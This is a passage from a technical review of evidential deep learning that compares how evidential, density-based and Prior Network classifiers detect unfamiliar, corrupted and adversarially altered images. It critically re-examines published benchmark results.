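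Tang and colleagues claim that their method significantly outperforms the best evidential baselines on standard and medical image sets. They also prove that adding 1 to each $e_k$ minimises an upper bound on the model's error on new data. This is in tension with Re-EDL, which tunes the added amount, but the value that minimises the bound need not minimise the error itself.

Another variant, by Yoon and Kim (2025), replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible distribution. An ordinary Dirichlet with all parameters above 1 has a single peak. The more flexible distribution can have several, so it can represent "either a cat or a dog, but not a mixture of the two".

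*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) builds on the density-based counts of Posterior Network. Its credal classifier combines several of these models, each trained from a different random seed. Each model converts its counts into class probabilities, and all the weighted averages of these predictions form a credal set. If the models disagree, the set is wide, and the classifier can decline to answer. A second version uses intervals and needs only one trained model.

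They tested these classifiers with three familiar sets, pairing MNIST with unfamiliar images of clothing and Japanese characters, CIFAR-10 with house numbers and photographs of scenes, and CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet. They claim state-of-the-art detection using epistemic and total uncertainty as scores.

Credal classifiers' scores do not measure the evidence count. If every model's counts fell to zero on an unfamiliar image, every model would predict an even split across the classes, and the credal set would shrink to a single point. The models would then agree, so disagreement would not reveal that the image was unfamiliar, although the high entropy of the prediction would. A credal classifier can therefore detect unfamiliar images because its models' counts fail in different ways.

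### Comparison with simpler detectors

The re-run compares evidential methods only with one another. It doesn't show whether training an evidential network is worthwhile, since several other detectors work on an ordinary classifier without retraining. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compares both kinds of method on CIFAR-10. All the models use ResNet-18, a common image network.

The energy score and the maximum softmax probability use only the classifier's outputs. Two other detectors use its features, the 512 numbers from which the last layer computes the logits. The nearest-neighbour detector measures how far an image's features are from those of the most similar training images. The Mahalanobis detector averages the features of each class and measures the distance from the image's features to the closest average, giving more weight to deviations in directions where familiar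 features vary little. The ensemble's score is the variance of the predictions of five separately trained networks.

The unfamiliar images were house numbers, 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no counterpart in CIFAR-10, and random noise. Ray used vacuity as the score for the evidential network, so this experiment tests the evidence count directly.

| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 classes | Noise | Average AUROC |
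|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuity (evidential network) | 0.843 | 0.795 | 0.937 | 0.858 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.859 | 0.827 | 0.914 | 0.867 |
| Energy | 0.838 | 0.855 | 0.948 | 0.880 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.877 | 0.878 | 0.893 | 0.883 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.991 | 0.897 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.607 | 0.575 | 0.856 | 0.679 |

The evidence count fell on most unfamiliar images, including noise. The result for noise counts against the claim by Tang and colleagues that the original approach inevitably gives noise massive evidence. But vacuity did no better than the softmax probability that evidential models are meant to improve on, and it did clearly worse on the CIFAR-100 classes, the set most similar to the familiar images of the three tested. The evidential network was also less accurate than the ordinary one, at 82.0% against 87.1%.

 

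The exact order of the detectors is uncertain, because Ray ran each baseline only once. Over five runs, one version of Ray's method varied by 0.0085 in average AUROC, about as much as the gap between vacuity and softmax probability. The ordinary network also looks undertrained, because the same architecture reached 93.0% accuracy with dropout and the ensemble reached 95.3%. The energy and feature-based detectors all relied on that network, so they might improve with a better one.

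The evidential network also differs from the one in the re-run. Ray trained it with a logarithmic loss instead of the squared error that Sensoy and colleagues preferred. It reached 0.843 on house numbers, while Shen and colleagues measured 0.962 for the original loss, using mutual information as the score. Because the loss, score, network and training schedule all differ, neither figure represents the performance of evidential models in general on this pair of datasets.

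Simple detectors are just as sensitive to implementation details. The Mahalanobis distance did worst in the table, but Ray's method, which also relies on it, averaged 0.948. Ray's method rescales the features to unit length, adds features from an earlier layer, and combines the distance with two other scores in a small network. The comparison is not quite fair, because Ray trained that network on other house numbers and on noise. But a version trained only on noise still reached 0.922 on house numbers and 0.891 on the CIFAR-100 classes, so most of the gain apparently came from better use of the features.

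### When a low count marks a class

All of these tests pool the familiar classes, which can hide differences between them. Davies and colleagues reported in 2023 that the Dirichlet strength of evidential networks can differ between classes on familiar data. A low evidence count may therefore reflect an image's class rather than its novelty.

The original loss can produce such differences by itself. In a ten-class problem with the penalty on misleading evidence at full weight, suppose 1% of the images with a certain appearance are labeled as a second class. The loss is then lowest when the network outputs about 37 units of evidence for the main class, which gives a vacuity of 0.21. If 10% have the second label, the best output is only about 4 units, and the vacuity is 0.70. The loss penalizes evidence for the main class whenever the second label appears, so the network learns to output less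 evidence for classes that are easy to confuse. Losses with a fixed target of $1/\lambda$ would give both kinds of image the same count.

Suppose a model is trained on ten equally common classes. Images from nine of them have a vacuity of 0.21, images from the tenth have 0.70, and unfamiliar images have 0.50. The AUROC is then a respectable 0.9, even though the detector ranks every image of the tenth class as more novel than every unfamiliar image. A threshold of 0.6 would flag only images of the tenth class.

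The same effect can make a detector look better than it is. In the five-class test of Sensoy and colleagues, a network trained without cats will probably classify many cats as dogs. If dogs receive little evidence because they are hard to tell from horses, these cats will receive little evidence too, and the detector will appear to have identified them as unfamiliar. Comparing each unfamiliar image only with familiar images assigned to the same class would reveal this, because the cats would then have to receive less evidence than the dogs.

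## Experiments with density estimates and with examples of unfamiliar data

Most of the networks in those tests were trained only on familiar images, with a loss that doesn't constrain their output on unfamiliar ones. Density-based counts and training on outliers both add a constraint, which should make the signal more reliable. It often does in their inventors' tests, but in the re-run by Shen and colleagues, neither design beat the original evidential loss on CIFAR-10, and one density-based model ranked familiar and unfamiliar images backwards.

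### Posterior Network's own tests

Charpentier and colleagues used the Dirichlet strength as their score, so their tests measure the evidence count directly. The table gives AUPR, with familiar inputs as the positive class. For the electric motors, they removed two of the 11 classes from the training data and used them as the unfamiliar inputs. The Prior Networks were trained with random noise as outliers.

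| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Posterior Network | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Two omitted classes | 88.7% | 38.1% |
| Handwritten digits | Japanese characters | 94.6% | 53.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 97.2% | 72.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 77.7% | 49.4% |

The last row looks weaker than it is, because house numbers probably outnumbered photographs in the test. If the test combined the 12,000 held-out photographs with the standard SVHN test set of 26,032 images, random guessing would score 32%, and ranking every photograph below every house number would score 17.8%. A smaller Prior Network in the same experiments also scored 17.8% on house numbers with unscaled pixel values, so the test very likely used this mix.

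The Prior Networks were weak baselines, though. The one in the last row classified only 64.8% of familiar photographs correctly, compared with 84.9% for Posterior Network, while Malinin and Gales had reported 92.5% for their own Prior Network.

Charpentier and colleagues also removed the density from the motor model, and AUPR fell from 88.7% to 31.2%. Accuracy fell from 98% to 55% as well, so the lower AUPR may partly reflect a worse classifier rather than the missing density. In a cleaner comparison, they kept the density but fitted it to an already trained encoder instead of training the two together. Accuracy stayed at 98%, and AUPR was 71.8%.

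The encoder also affected detection. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the evidence count gave an AUPR of 77.7% with VGG-16 (a standard image network) and 72.3% with a ResNet, even though the ResNet classified more accurately. Two versions with a simple convolutional encoder scored 72.8% and 57.7%. With maximum probability, they scored 72.8% and 72.2%, so the evidence count was much less stable than maximum probability.

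### The density-based models in the re-run

Shen and colleagues tested Posterior Network, Natural Posterior Network and a reverse Prior Network on the same images as the other evidential methods. The table gives AUROC by mutual information (MI) and by differential entropy (DE). The last column is the average over the same four unfamiliar sets for models trained on CIFAR-100.

| Model and score | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted | Average | Average, CIFAR-100 |
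|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, MI | 0.944 | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.968 | 0.918 | 0.673 |
| Posterior, DE | 0.955 | 0.906 | 0.868 | 0.978 | 0.927 | 0.704 |
| Natural Posterior, MI | 0.178 | 0.210 | 0.263 | 0.149 | 0.200 | 0.487 |
| Natural Posterior, DE | 0.670 | 0.606 | 0.546 | 0.697 | 0.630 | 0.546 |
| Prior, MI | 0.726 | 0.798 | 0.740 | 0.776 | 0.760 | 0.706 |
| Prior, DE | 0.776 | 0.827 | 0.774 | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.700 |

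Posterior Network did well on CIFAR-10, but the original loss, which uses no density estimate, averaged 0.929 when inputs were scored by mutual information. On CIFAR-100 the two methods were almost level, at 0.673 and 0.669. The density estimate therefore brought no clear benefit on these images.

Natural Posterior Network's result is much stranger, because an AUROC of 0.178 means that the house number had *lower* mutual information than the familiar photograph in about 82% of pairs. The same models ranked the house number as more novel in 67% of pairs when scored by differential entropy, although both scores come from the same Dirichlet parameters. The models had learned the task, since they classified 83.2% of familiar photographs correctly. Shen and colleagues followed the official implementation's suggested training schedule.

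Reversing the mutual-information score would turn the result of 0.178 into 0.822, but this would not work on CIFAR-100, where the results lie between 0.416 and 0.564. A user would also need labelled examples of unfamiliar inputs to discover that a score needs reversing, and density-based models are supposed to make such examples unnecessary.

### Feature collapse

Charpentier and colleagues trained a Posterior Network on handwritten digits with a latent space of only two dimensions, so they could draw it as a map. The map looked right, with low uncertainty where the digits lay and high uncertainty in the empty regions. Shen and colleagues also trained a two-dimensional version, and they plotted where unfamiliar inputs landed as well.

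Of the model's two stages, only the encoder failed. It mapped the unfamiliar inputs to the same region as the familiar ones, where the density was high, so they received plenty of evidence. The normalizing flows worked correctly, giving high uncertainty in the regions away from the training data.

A better density estimate can't fix this. In Shen and colleagues' plot, the density estimate was fine and the encoder caused the problem, though they present the experiment as a sign that density models struggle as the number of dimensions rises. Two dimensions is an extreme case, since the encoder has to discard nearly everything about the input. More dimensions would leave room to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones, although Charpentier and colleagues found that too many made performance worse.

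### Combining a density with the network's output

Yoon and Kim (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, start from a different failure. They trained a network with the original evidential loss on two interleaved crescents of points, one per class. Uncertainty was high mainly along the boundary between the crescents and low elsewhere, including at points far from both. The piecewise-affine argument allows this behaviour.

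Their method, Density Aware EDL, trains an evidential network first and adds the density afterwards. It fits one normal distribution per class to the features of the training images, and computes the logarithm of the combined density for a new image. It then rescales this number so that the lowest value on the training set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and cuts off anything outside that range. The result, $s(x)$, multiplies the logits:

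$$\alpha_k = \exp\big(s(x)\,z_k\big)$$

Suppose a three-class network has logits of 6, 1 and 0. With $s = 1$, the top probability is 0.99 and the vacuity is 0.007. With $s = 0.5$, they are 0.88 and 0.13. With $s = 0$, every parameter is 1, so the classes have equal probability and the vacuity is 1, however large the logits are.

The least typical training image sets the zero of the rescaling, so a single mislabelled or damaged image can shift the whole scale. If log densities on the training set run from −2,000 to 500 because of one such image, an unfamiliar image with a log density of −500 still gets $s = 0.6$.

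Yoon and Kim try to prevent feature collapse with spectral normalization, which limits how far each layer can stretch distances. In a network built from residual blocks, which add a correction to their input, this can also stop inputs from merging. If the correction stretches distances by a factor of at most 0.9, each block preserves at least a tenth of the distance between two inputs. After eight blocks, only a hundred-millionth of the original distance is guaranteed. Their result about distance in the input space also assumes residual blocks, but their CIFAR-10 experiments use VGG-16, which has none. In VGG-16, spectral normalization limits stretching but does not rule out collapse.

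The method still had the best scores in their comparison. The table gives the AUPR when images are ranked by Dirichlet strength, again with familiar images as the positive class.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Original loss | Posterior Network | Density Aware EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Japanese characters | 96.3% | 94.6% | 99.9% |
| Digits, clothing | 98.1% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 79.1% | 77.7% | 85.5% |
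| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 84.2% | 82.1% | 88.2% |

Most of the full version's lead apparently comes from changes to the training itself, not from the density. The density multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, so Yoon and Kim could switch it on and off in the same trained networks. In the full version, it raised AUPR on house numbers from 84.6% to 85.5%, less than the spread between runs, and on CIFAR-100 from 87.5% to 88.2%. In a simpler version, it raised AUPR on house numbers more, from 80.5% to 85.0%.

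The inventors reported these results themselves and copied the rival methods' scores from earlier papers. Ray's comparison did not include this method, but it gives some reason for caution because the Mahalanobis detector, which did worst there, also relies on the averages and spread of each class's features.

### Prior Networks and batch normalization

The Prior Network in the re-run was trained on unfamiliar photographs, which should have given it an advantage. For CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 images as outliers, it averaged 0.760 by mutual information, well below the 0.943 of Belief Matching, which used no outliers. For CIFAR-100, its outliers came from TinyImageNet. That was also the test set on which it did worst, at 0.616, so a poor choice of outliers can hardly explain the failure there.

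Shen and colleagues found that training was unstable. The losses fluctuated because the familiar images and the outliers changed the network in conflicting ways, so the researchers kept the version with the best validation accuracy. Accuracy on familiar images does not measure how well the network separates them from outliers, so this rule may have favoured poor detectors.

Shen and colleagues then removed the batch normalization layers from VGG-16 and ResNet versions of the Prior Network, and detection improved. These layers, which many image networks contain, standardise activations using the mean and spread of the current batch during training, and running averages afterwards. One possible reason for the improvement is that familiar images and outliers have different averages, so the statistics a layer uses in training may not suit either group later.

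This helps to explain why published results for Prior Networks differ so much. In *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (2020), Nandy, Hsu and Lee also trained a reverse Prior Network on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as outliers and tested it on TinyImageNet. They got an AUROC of 0.978 by mutual information, while Shen and colleagues got 0.740. Both groups nominally used the same loss, familiar data, outliers and test set, so the difference must come from details of the networks and their training. Some groups, including Charpentier and colleagues, used noise as outliers, which adds another source of disagreement.

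### When ambiguous inputs look unfamiliar

Nandy and colleagues address a different problem. In theory, the reverse loss gives an ambiguous familiar input as much total evidence as a clear one, but common uncertainty scores depend on how the network divides that evidence among the classes. Nandy and colleagues compare two Dirichlet distributions with the same strength of 102. The one representing a clear input has parameters of 0.01, 0.01 and 101.98, and the one representing an ambiguous input has a parameter of 34 for each class.

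| Parameters | Strength | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.01, 101.98 | 102 | 0.0008 | −199.1 |
| 34, 34, 34 | 102 | 0.0097 | −3.45 |

Both scores rise for the ambiguous input, as they should for an unfamiliar one. In practice, the evidence count also falls on difficult familiar images. Nandy and colleagues used it to detect familiar images that a Prior Network had misclassified, and the AUROC was 0.887 on CIFAR-10 and 0.731 on CIFAR-100.

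They change the target for outliers because a flat Dirichlet looks too much like the output for an ambiguous input. The new target has parameters below 1, which concentrates the density in the corners, where one class has nearly all the probability. This corresponds to being sure that a single class is right without knowing which.

For this they return to $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, and use a separate loss for each kind of input:

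$$L_{\text{familiar}} = -\ln \hat{p}_y - \frac{\lambda_{\text{in}}}{K}\sum_k \sigma(z_k), \qquad L_{\text{outlier}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln \hat{p}_k - \frac{\lambda_{\text{out}}}{K}\sum_k \sigma(z_k)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term of each loss controls the predicted probabilities, and the second controls the strength. With a positive $\lambda_{\text{in}}$, training raises the logits on familiar images, and with a negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ it lowers them on outliers. Nandy and colleagues first considered using the strength in place of the sigmoids, but the strength has no upper limit, so it would outweigh the classification term.

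With three classes, parameters of 3 each give a mutual information of 0.10, not far from the 0.03 of an ambiguous input with parameters of 10 each. Lowering the parameters from 3 to 0.1 each raises mutual information to 0.84, but differential entropy falls from −1.2 to −13.0 because the density is sharply concentrated in the corners of the simplex. A detector that flags inputs with high differential entropy as unfamiliar therefore fails. On CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, AUROC was 0.990 by mutual information and 0.060 by differential entropy. The cause of this failure is known and intended, unlike with Natural Posterior Network.

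The full method performed best in their tests, but the corners contributed only a small part of the gain. The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as outliers and TinyImageNet as the test data. The ordinary classifiers use maximum probability as their score, and the others use mutual information.

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 0.688 |
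| Ordinary classifier, even split as target for outliers | 0.895 |
| Reverse Prior Network | 0.838 |
| New loss, positive $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ | 0.922 |
| New loss, $\lambda_{\text{out}} = 0$ | 0.936 |
| New loss, negative $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ | 0.945 |

Pushing outliers into the corners improved the result by 0.009 over a loss that did not constrain their strength. The second row matters more for the evidence count, because there an ordinary softmax classifier trained with the same outliers beat the reverse Prior Network. Most of the improvement over the first row came from showing the network unfamiliar images, which doesn't require a Dirichlet distribution.

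The remedy was meant to help separate misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but here too it worked unevenly. Nandy and colleagues combined maximum probability with differential entropy and measured the KL divergence between the values for misclassified familiar images and those for TinyImageNet images. With the remedy, the divergence rose from 1.8 to 44.5 for networks trained on CIFAR-100, but only from 1.4 to 2.1 for those trained on CIFAR-10.

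### From one kind of outlier to another

How useful outliers are in training depends on whether a network trained to assign low evidence to one kind of unfamiliar input also assigns low evidence to others. Charpentier and colleagues tested this with Prior Networks for handwritten digits, using either noise or pictures of clothing as the outliers. The scores are AUPR, with inputs ranked by Dirichlet strength.

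| Test images | Noise as outliers | Clothing as outliers | Posterior Network, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 72.2% | 100.0% | 97.2% |
| Japanese characters | 53.8% | 78.1% | 94.6% |
| Japanese characters, unscaled | 8.9% | 9.1% | 100.0% |

Training with clothing images as outliers helped the network detect Japanese characters, but far less than it helped with clothing. It did not help with characters whose pixel values were unscaled. If the test set paired 14,000 digits with all 70,000 characters, the lowest possible score would be 8.8%, so nearly every unscaled character received more evidence than nearly every digit. Training with noise as outliers gave poor results throughout with the reverse loss. With the older forward loss, however, the same kind of outliers gave 93.4% on ordinary Japanese characters, according to the figures that Yoon and Kim reprint, so the type of outlier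 only partly explains the results.

Training with photographs as outliers carries over better to other photographs. The reverse Prior Network of Nandy and colleagues, trained on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as outliers, scored 0.978 on TinyImageNet and 0.987 on LSUN, a collection of scenes, but only 0.822 on STL-10. The STL-10 score is less bad than it looks, since STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10 and many of its images show familiar objects. For networks trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as outliers, this overlap helps the detector, because most STL-10 images then show the same kinds of object as the outliers. The STL-10 score there was 0.893, and 0.968 with the new loss. A high score on a supposedly new dataset can therefore reflect its similarity to the training outliers.

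Sensoy and colleagues (2020) and Hu and colleagues (2021) generated artificial outliers instead. This removes the need to collect unfamiliar data, but the method must still determine how far the outliers should be from the familiar data. Outliers that are too close lower the evidence for familiar inputs, and distant ones leave a wide gap in which the loss does not constrain the evidence count. A generator that learns from the training images can produce examples near them, but it has no information about kinds of objects that those images do not contain. Nandy and colleagues used real photographs, citing earlier work in which such photographs performed better than generated examples.

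## Corrupted, naturally shifted and deliberately perturbed inputs

A network trained on animals and vehicles should always abstain on an image of a house number, which belongs to none of its classes. Many other inputs differ from the training data only in degree. A photograph may be blurred, a scan may come from a new machine, or an attacker may slightly alter some pixel values, and the correct label often stays the same. For these inputs, the evidence count should fall if the shift makes the prediction unreliable, but a fall on an input that the network still classifies correctly is a false alarm.

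### One rotated digit

Sensoy and colleagues also gave an evidential network the rotated 1 that the softmax network had confidently misclassified. Its class probabilities fell sharply once the digit was rotated past about 50 degrees, and its uncertainty rose, although it had not been trained on rotated digits either.

Sensoy and colleagues plotted only one image of one digit, so their result shows that evidence can fall as an input moves gradually away from the training data, but not how often it does. The digit was a 1, which on its side is a horizontal stroke that resembles no digit. A 6 would be a harder case, because turning it upside down makes a good 9. A network that outputs plenty of evidence for 9 would be right about the shape, and no detector could tell from the image alone that the digit had been rotated.

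Larger sets of altered images give mixed results. In the re-run by Shen and colleagues, models trained with the original loss detected corrupted photographs almost perfectly when there were ten classes but no better than chance when there were a hundred.

### New spoofing methods and new hospitals

Fake speech is a naturally occurring example of gradual shift. As speech synthesis improves, a detector will receive fakes made by methods that were not in its training data, and the correct label is still "fake".

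*FADEL* (Kang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) replaces the softmax output of two existing fake-speech detectors with an evidential one. It trains them on ASVspoof 2019, a benchmark with six spoofing methods in its training data and 13 others in its test data. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected. Each figure is an average of three runs.

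| Detector and test | Softmax | Evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Res-TSSDNet, 2019 test | 3.53% | 2.92% |
| AASIST, 2019 test | 1.47% | 1.21% |
| AASIST, 2021 test | 8.08% | 5.60% |

In the last row, the detector was trained on the 2019 data and tested on the 2021 edition of the benchmark. ASAM, a competing training method designed to improve generalisation, reached 6.10% on the same test.

These gains are in classification, however, because the detectors ranked recordings by the predicted probability that they were genuine, not by vacuity. To check the uncertainty itself, Kang and colleagues plotted the average vacuity for each of the 13 new methods against its error rate. The two rose together, with three exceptions, which suggests that evidence was lower on fakes that were harder to classify. The plot doesn't show that evidence was lower on new methods than on the six familiar ones, because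 it included only new methods. It's also hard to tell from an average for each method whether vacuity would flag the individual recordings that fool the detector.

In medicine the possible shifts are more varied. Hong and colleagues list seven ways a new image can differ from the training set: imaging type, body part, view, image quality, acquisition protocol, disease or tissue type, and patient group. Hospitals often follow different protocols, and a chest X-ray taken from the front differs visibly from one taken from behind. A network trained on adults may be given an image of a child, or of a patient with an implant. They also caution that evidential training uses only familiar data, but they base this warning on how the method works, not on its measured performance on scans from another hospital.

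The audio results also come from collected data, in which researchers know which recordings are fake. A bank that ran such a detector on live calls would find out whether a call was fake in only some cases, and the mix of spoofing methods would change over time. The bank therefore couldn't work out from a low benchmark error rate how many of its alarms would be correct.

### The 2018 attack test

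An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually in a way a person would consider irrelevant, to make a network misclassify it. Sensoy and colleagues tested their networks with the fast gradient sign method, which alters the input in a single step. On handwritten digits, a network with dropout kept the highest accuracy as the changes grew, but it was overconfident even when it was wrong. The evidential network's wrong predictions had very high entropy. The five-class CIFAR-10 test gave a similar result. The evidential network's advantage was in signalling mistakes rather than avoiding them, although the abstract claims unprecedented "endurance against adversarial perturbations".

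The 2018 test measured entropy, but later papers turned its result into a claim about the evidence count. *Uncertainty Aware AI ML* (2018) states that the method generates less evidence on adversarial examples. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a detector of attacks on vision sensors, still gives reduced evidence as the reason such inputs should receive high uncertainty.

### Stronger attacks on the label

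Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, ran a much harder test on four Dirichlet-based models: the original evidential loss, a reverse Prior Network, Posterior Network and a distilled ensemble. Three of the five researchers had invented Posterior Network. The attack took many small steps instead of one, and the researchers scored novelty mainly by differential entropy.

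They measured the size of a change as its Euclidean length over all pixel values. If those values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 0.5 spread equally over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photograph alters each by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 255 brightness steps.

In the first experiment, the attack was designed only to change the predicted class. The table gives the AUPR for distinguishing altered photographs from unaltered ones. With equal numbers of both, random guessing gives an AUPR of 50%, and the worst possible ranking gives 30.7%.

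| Model | Length 0.1 | Length 0.5 | Length 1 | Length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 48.4% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 42.5% |
| Prior Network | 53.3% | 55.6% | 49.2% | 35.4% |
| Posterior Network | 63.4% | 42.1% | 32.9% | 31.2% |
| Distilled ensemble | 55.8% | 57.3% | 38.7% | 31.4% |

Every model was worse at detecting altered photographs at length 4 than at length 0.1, even though larger changes should be easier to notice. At length 4, Posterior Network and the distilled ensemble scored close to the minimum, so they must have ranked almost every altered photograph as more familiar than almost every unaltered one. Kopetzki and colleagues reached the same conclusion with the other uncertainty measures, including the Dirichlet strength. In one of their illustrations, the strength for a photograph of a frog stayed about the same or rose after small changes switched the prediction to deer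 or bird.

A likely explanation is the way these models compute probabilities. The attack raises $-\ln \hat{p}_y$, the logarithmic loss for the correct class. In a ten-class model that adds 1 to each evidence value, removing all the evidence gives $\hat{p}_y = 0.1$ and a loss of 2.30. The loss can rise further only if wrong classes gain evidence. With 40 units on one wrong class it is 3.91, and with 400 units it is 6.02. A weak attack may stop when the correct class has lost its evidence and no other class has gained much, which leaves a low count, while a strong attack goes on to build up evidence for a wrong class.

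This would reconcile the results with those of 2018. Kopetzki and colleagues also tried the single-step attack, and Posterior Network and the distilled ensemble detected it better than they detected the stronger attack.

They doubt that detection is the right goal. They argue that a model should give the altered photograph the same label as the original, because a person would. By that standard, a high evidence count on an altered photograph of a frog is a fault only because it supports the wrong animal.

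### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

In the second experiment, the attack targeted differential entropy to make CIFAR-10 photographs look unfamiliar or house numbers look familiar. The table gives the AUPR for separating the two.

| Model | No change | Photographs altered, length 0.2 | Photographs altered, length 0.5 | House numbers altered, length 0.2 | House numbers altered, length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
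| Original loss | 80.3% | 45.4% | 21.7% | 46.5% | 34.6% |
| Prior Network | 54.4% | 30.0% | 17.9% | 30.7% | 19.5% |
| Posterior Network | 81.8% | 47.2% | 22.4% | 40.7% | 23.3% |
| Distilled ensemble | 82.8% | 59.2% | 28.9% | 57.2% | 20.8% |

With still larger changes, several scores settled at 15.4%. The paper describes unfamiliar images as the positive class, but 15.4% is exactly the lowest possible score for picking out 10,000 familiar photographs from a mix with the 26,032 standard SVHN test images. If that was the mix, guessing would score about 28%, so most of the models were worse than guessing at length 0.5, and a model that scored 15.4% ranked every SVHN image as more familiar than every familiar photograph.

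This is a worst case, because ordinary camera noise isn't designed to deceive a particular network, and an attack like this requires detailed knowledge of the model. But the result shows that many images on both sides of the boundary between high and low evidence lie very close to it.

On one dataset, of electric-motor measurements, Posterior Network's AUPR fell from 74.5% to 32.1% when the attack altered unfamiliar inputs by a length of 0.5, then rose to 99.4% at length 4. Kopetzki and colleagues suggest that density estimation works better on tabular data, and a density does have to fall far from the data. But an attacker allowed a change of length 4 could also make one of length 0.5, so the best attack can't become weaker as the limit grows. The 99.4% therefore reflects an attack that overshot, and it doesn't show that the detector is safe against larger changes.

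### Training for robustness

Kopetzki and colleagues also had the model classify many noisy copies of each image as familiar or unfamiliar, and took the majority label. If the majority is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no alteration to the image below a certain length can change the majority label. The table gives the share of images whose majority label was both correct and guaranteed, at the lowest noise level they used. The last two columns are for models trained on noisy images.

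| Model | Photographs, normal training | House numbers, normal training | Photographs, noise training | House numbers, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 53.2% | 54.9% | 58.9% | 92.9% |
| Prior Network | 83.2% | 3.7% | 1.5% | 97.5% |
| Posterior Network | 23.6% | 99.3% | 63.3% | 93.4% |
| Distilled ensemble | 63.7% | 27.9% | 68.6% | 86.3% |

They conclude that each model is robust either on familiar data or on unfamiliar data, but not on both. That is true of the Prior Network, which went from accepting nearly everything to rejecting nearly everything. For the other three models, training on noise looks more useful than they suggest. With the original loss, the average guaranteed length also rose, from 0.15 to 0.27 for photographs and from 0.11 to 0.27 for house numbers.

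Training on attacks against the label was less successful. With the original loss, it gave 29.4% for photographs and 96.6% for house numbers. Even for the better results, the guarantee covers the majority verdict over many copies, not the output of a single pass.

### Comparing evidence across altered copies

Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, also use several copies of each input, but they look for disagreement between them. Their method, conflict-aware EDL, works on an evidential network that is already trained. It makes copies with small alterations that should not affect the label, and passes each through the network. One of its two measures of conflict is

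$$C_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\alpha_k$ across the copies. Suppose that, in a ten-class problem, one copy gets 40 units of evidence for the first class and another gets 40 units for the second. Each of these classes then has parameters of 41 and 1, with a mean of 21 and a standard deviation of 20. The other classes do not vary, so $C_{\text{intra}}$ is 0.19. If both copies support the same class equally, it is 0. The other measure rises when a single copy gives strong evidence to competing classes. The more conflict there is, the more the method scales down the evidence.

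Barker and colleagues report coverage, the share of inputs the model answers rather than rejects. Coverage should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar or attacked ones. In the table, "smoothed" is a defence based on work by Kopetzki and colleagues, and "averaged copies" is the new method without the conflict adjustment.

| Data and method | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
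| Digits and clothing, original loss | 96.6% | 2.5% | 52.2% |
| Digits and clothing, smoothed | 96.1% | 2.4% | 48.8% |
| Digits and clothing, averaged copies | 94.9% | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| Digits and clothing, conflict-aware | 94.2% | 2.0% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers, original loss | 67.3% | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers, smoothed | 65.6% | 10.4% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers, averaged copies | 60.5% | 6.6% | 2.4% |
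| CIFAR-10 and house numbers, conflict-aware | 54.7% | 4.7% | 1.3% |

On digits, the method improves greatly against attacks with little loss in familiar coverage, but nearly all of the improvement comes from averaging the copies. The difference between the last two methods is much smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, the method rejects 45% of familiar photographs, compared with 33% for the original network, so it is hard to accept Barker and colleagues' description of the loss in familiar coverage as marginal. Any detector that accepts fewer images of every kind will also accept fewer attacked ones, so a comparison at equal familiar coverage would show how much the conflict adjustment adds.

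A repeat of the digit test used total evidence as the score, so it tested the evidence count directly. The original network still accepted more than half of the attacked images, while the conflict-aware version accepted far fewer. In a test with increasingly strong attacks, the original network's acceptance rate rose to nearly 70%, and the conflict-aware version's stayed below 20%.

The experiments also independently test Density Aware EDL, which outperformed the original loss in Yoon and Kim's tests. On digits and clothing, it resisted attacks better than the original loss, accepting 28.7% of attacked images. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, however, it accepted only 43.8% of familiar photographs and 20.4% of house numbers, both worse than the original loss, though its results varied widely between runs.

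Barker and colleagues call the method's extra inference time negligible. Each copy needs its own pass, so computation grows with the number of copies, although a graphics processor can handle several at once with little delay. The method has since appeared at a 2026 machine-learning conference, in *Robust Adversarial Quantification via Conflict-Aware Evidential Deep Learning*, but there seems to be no independent test of it yet. Such a test should include attacks designed to survive the alterations and produce the same wrong evidence in every copy. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, so good results against standard attacks do not establish that a defence will withstand other attacks.

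## Regression models and their scientific uses

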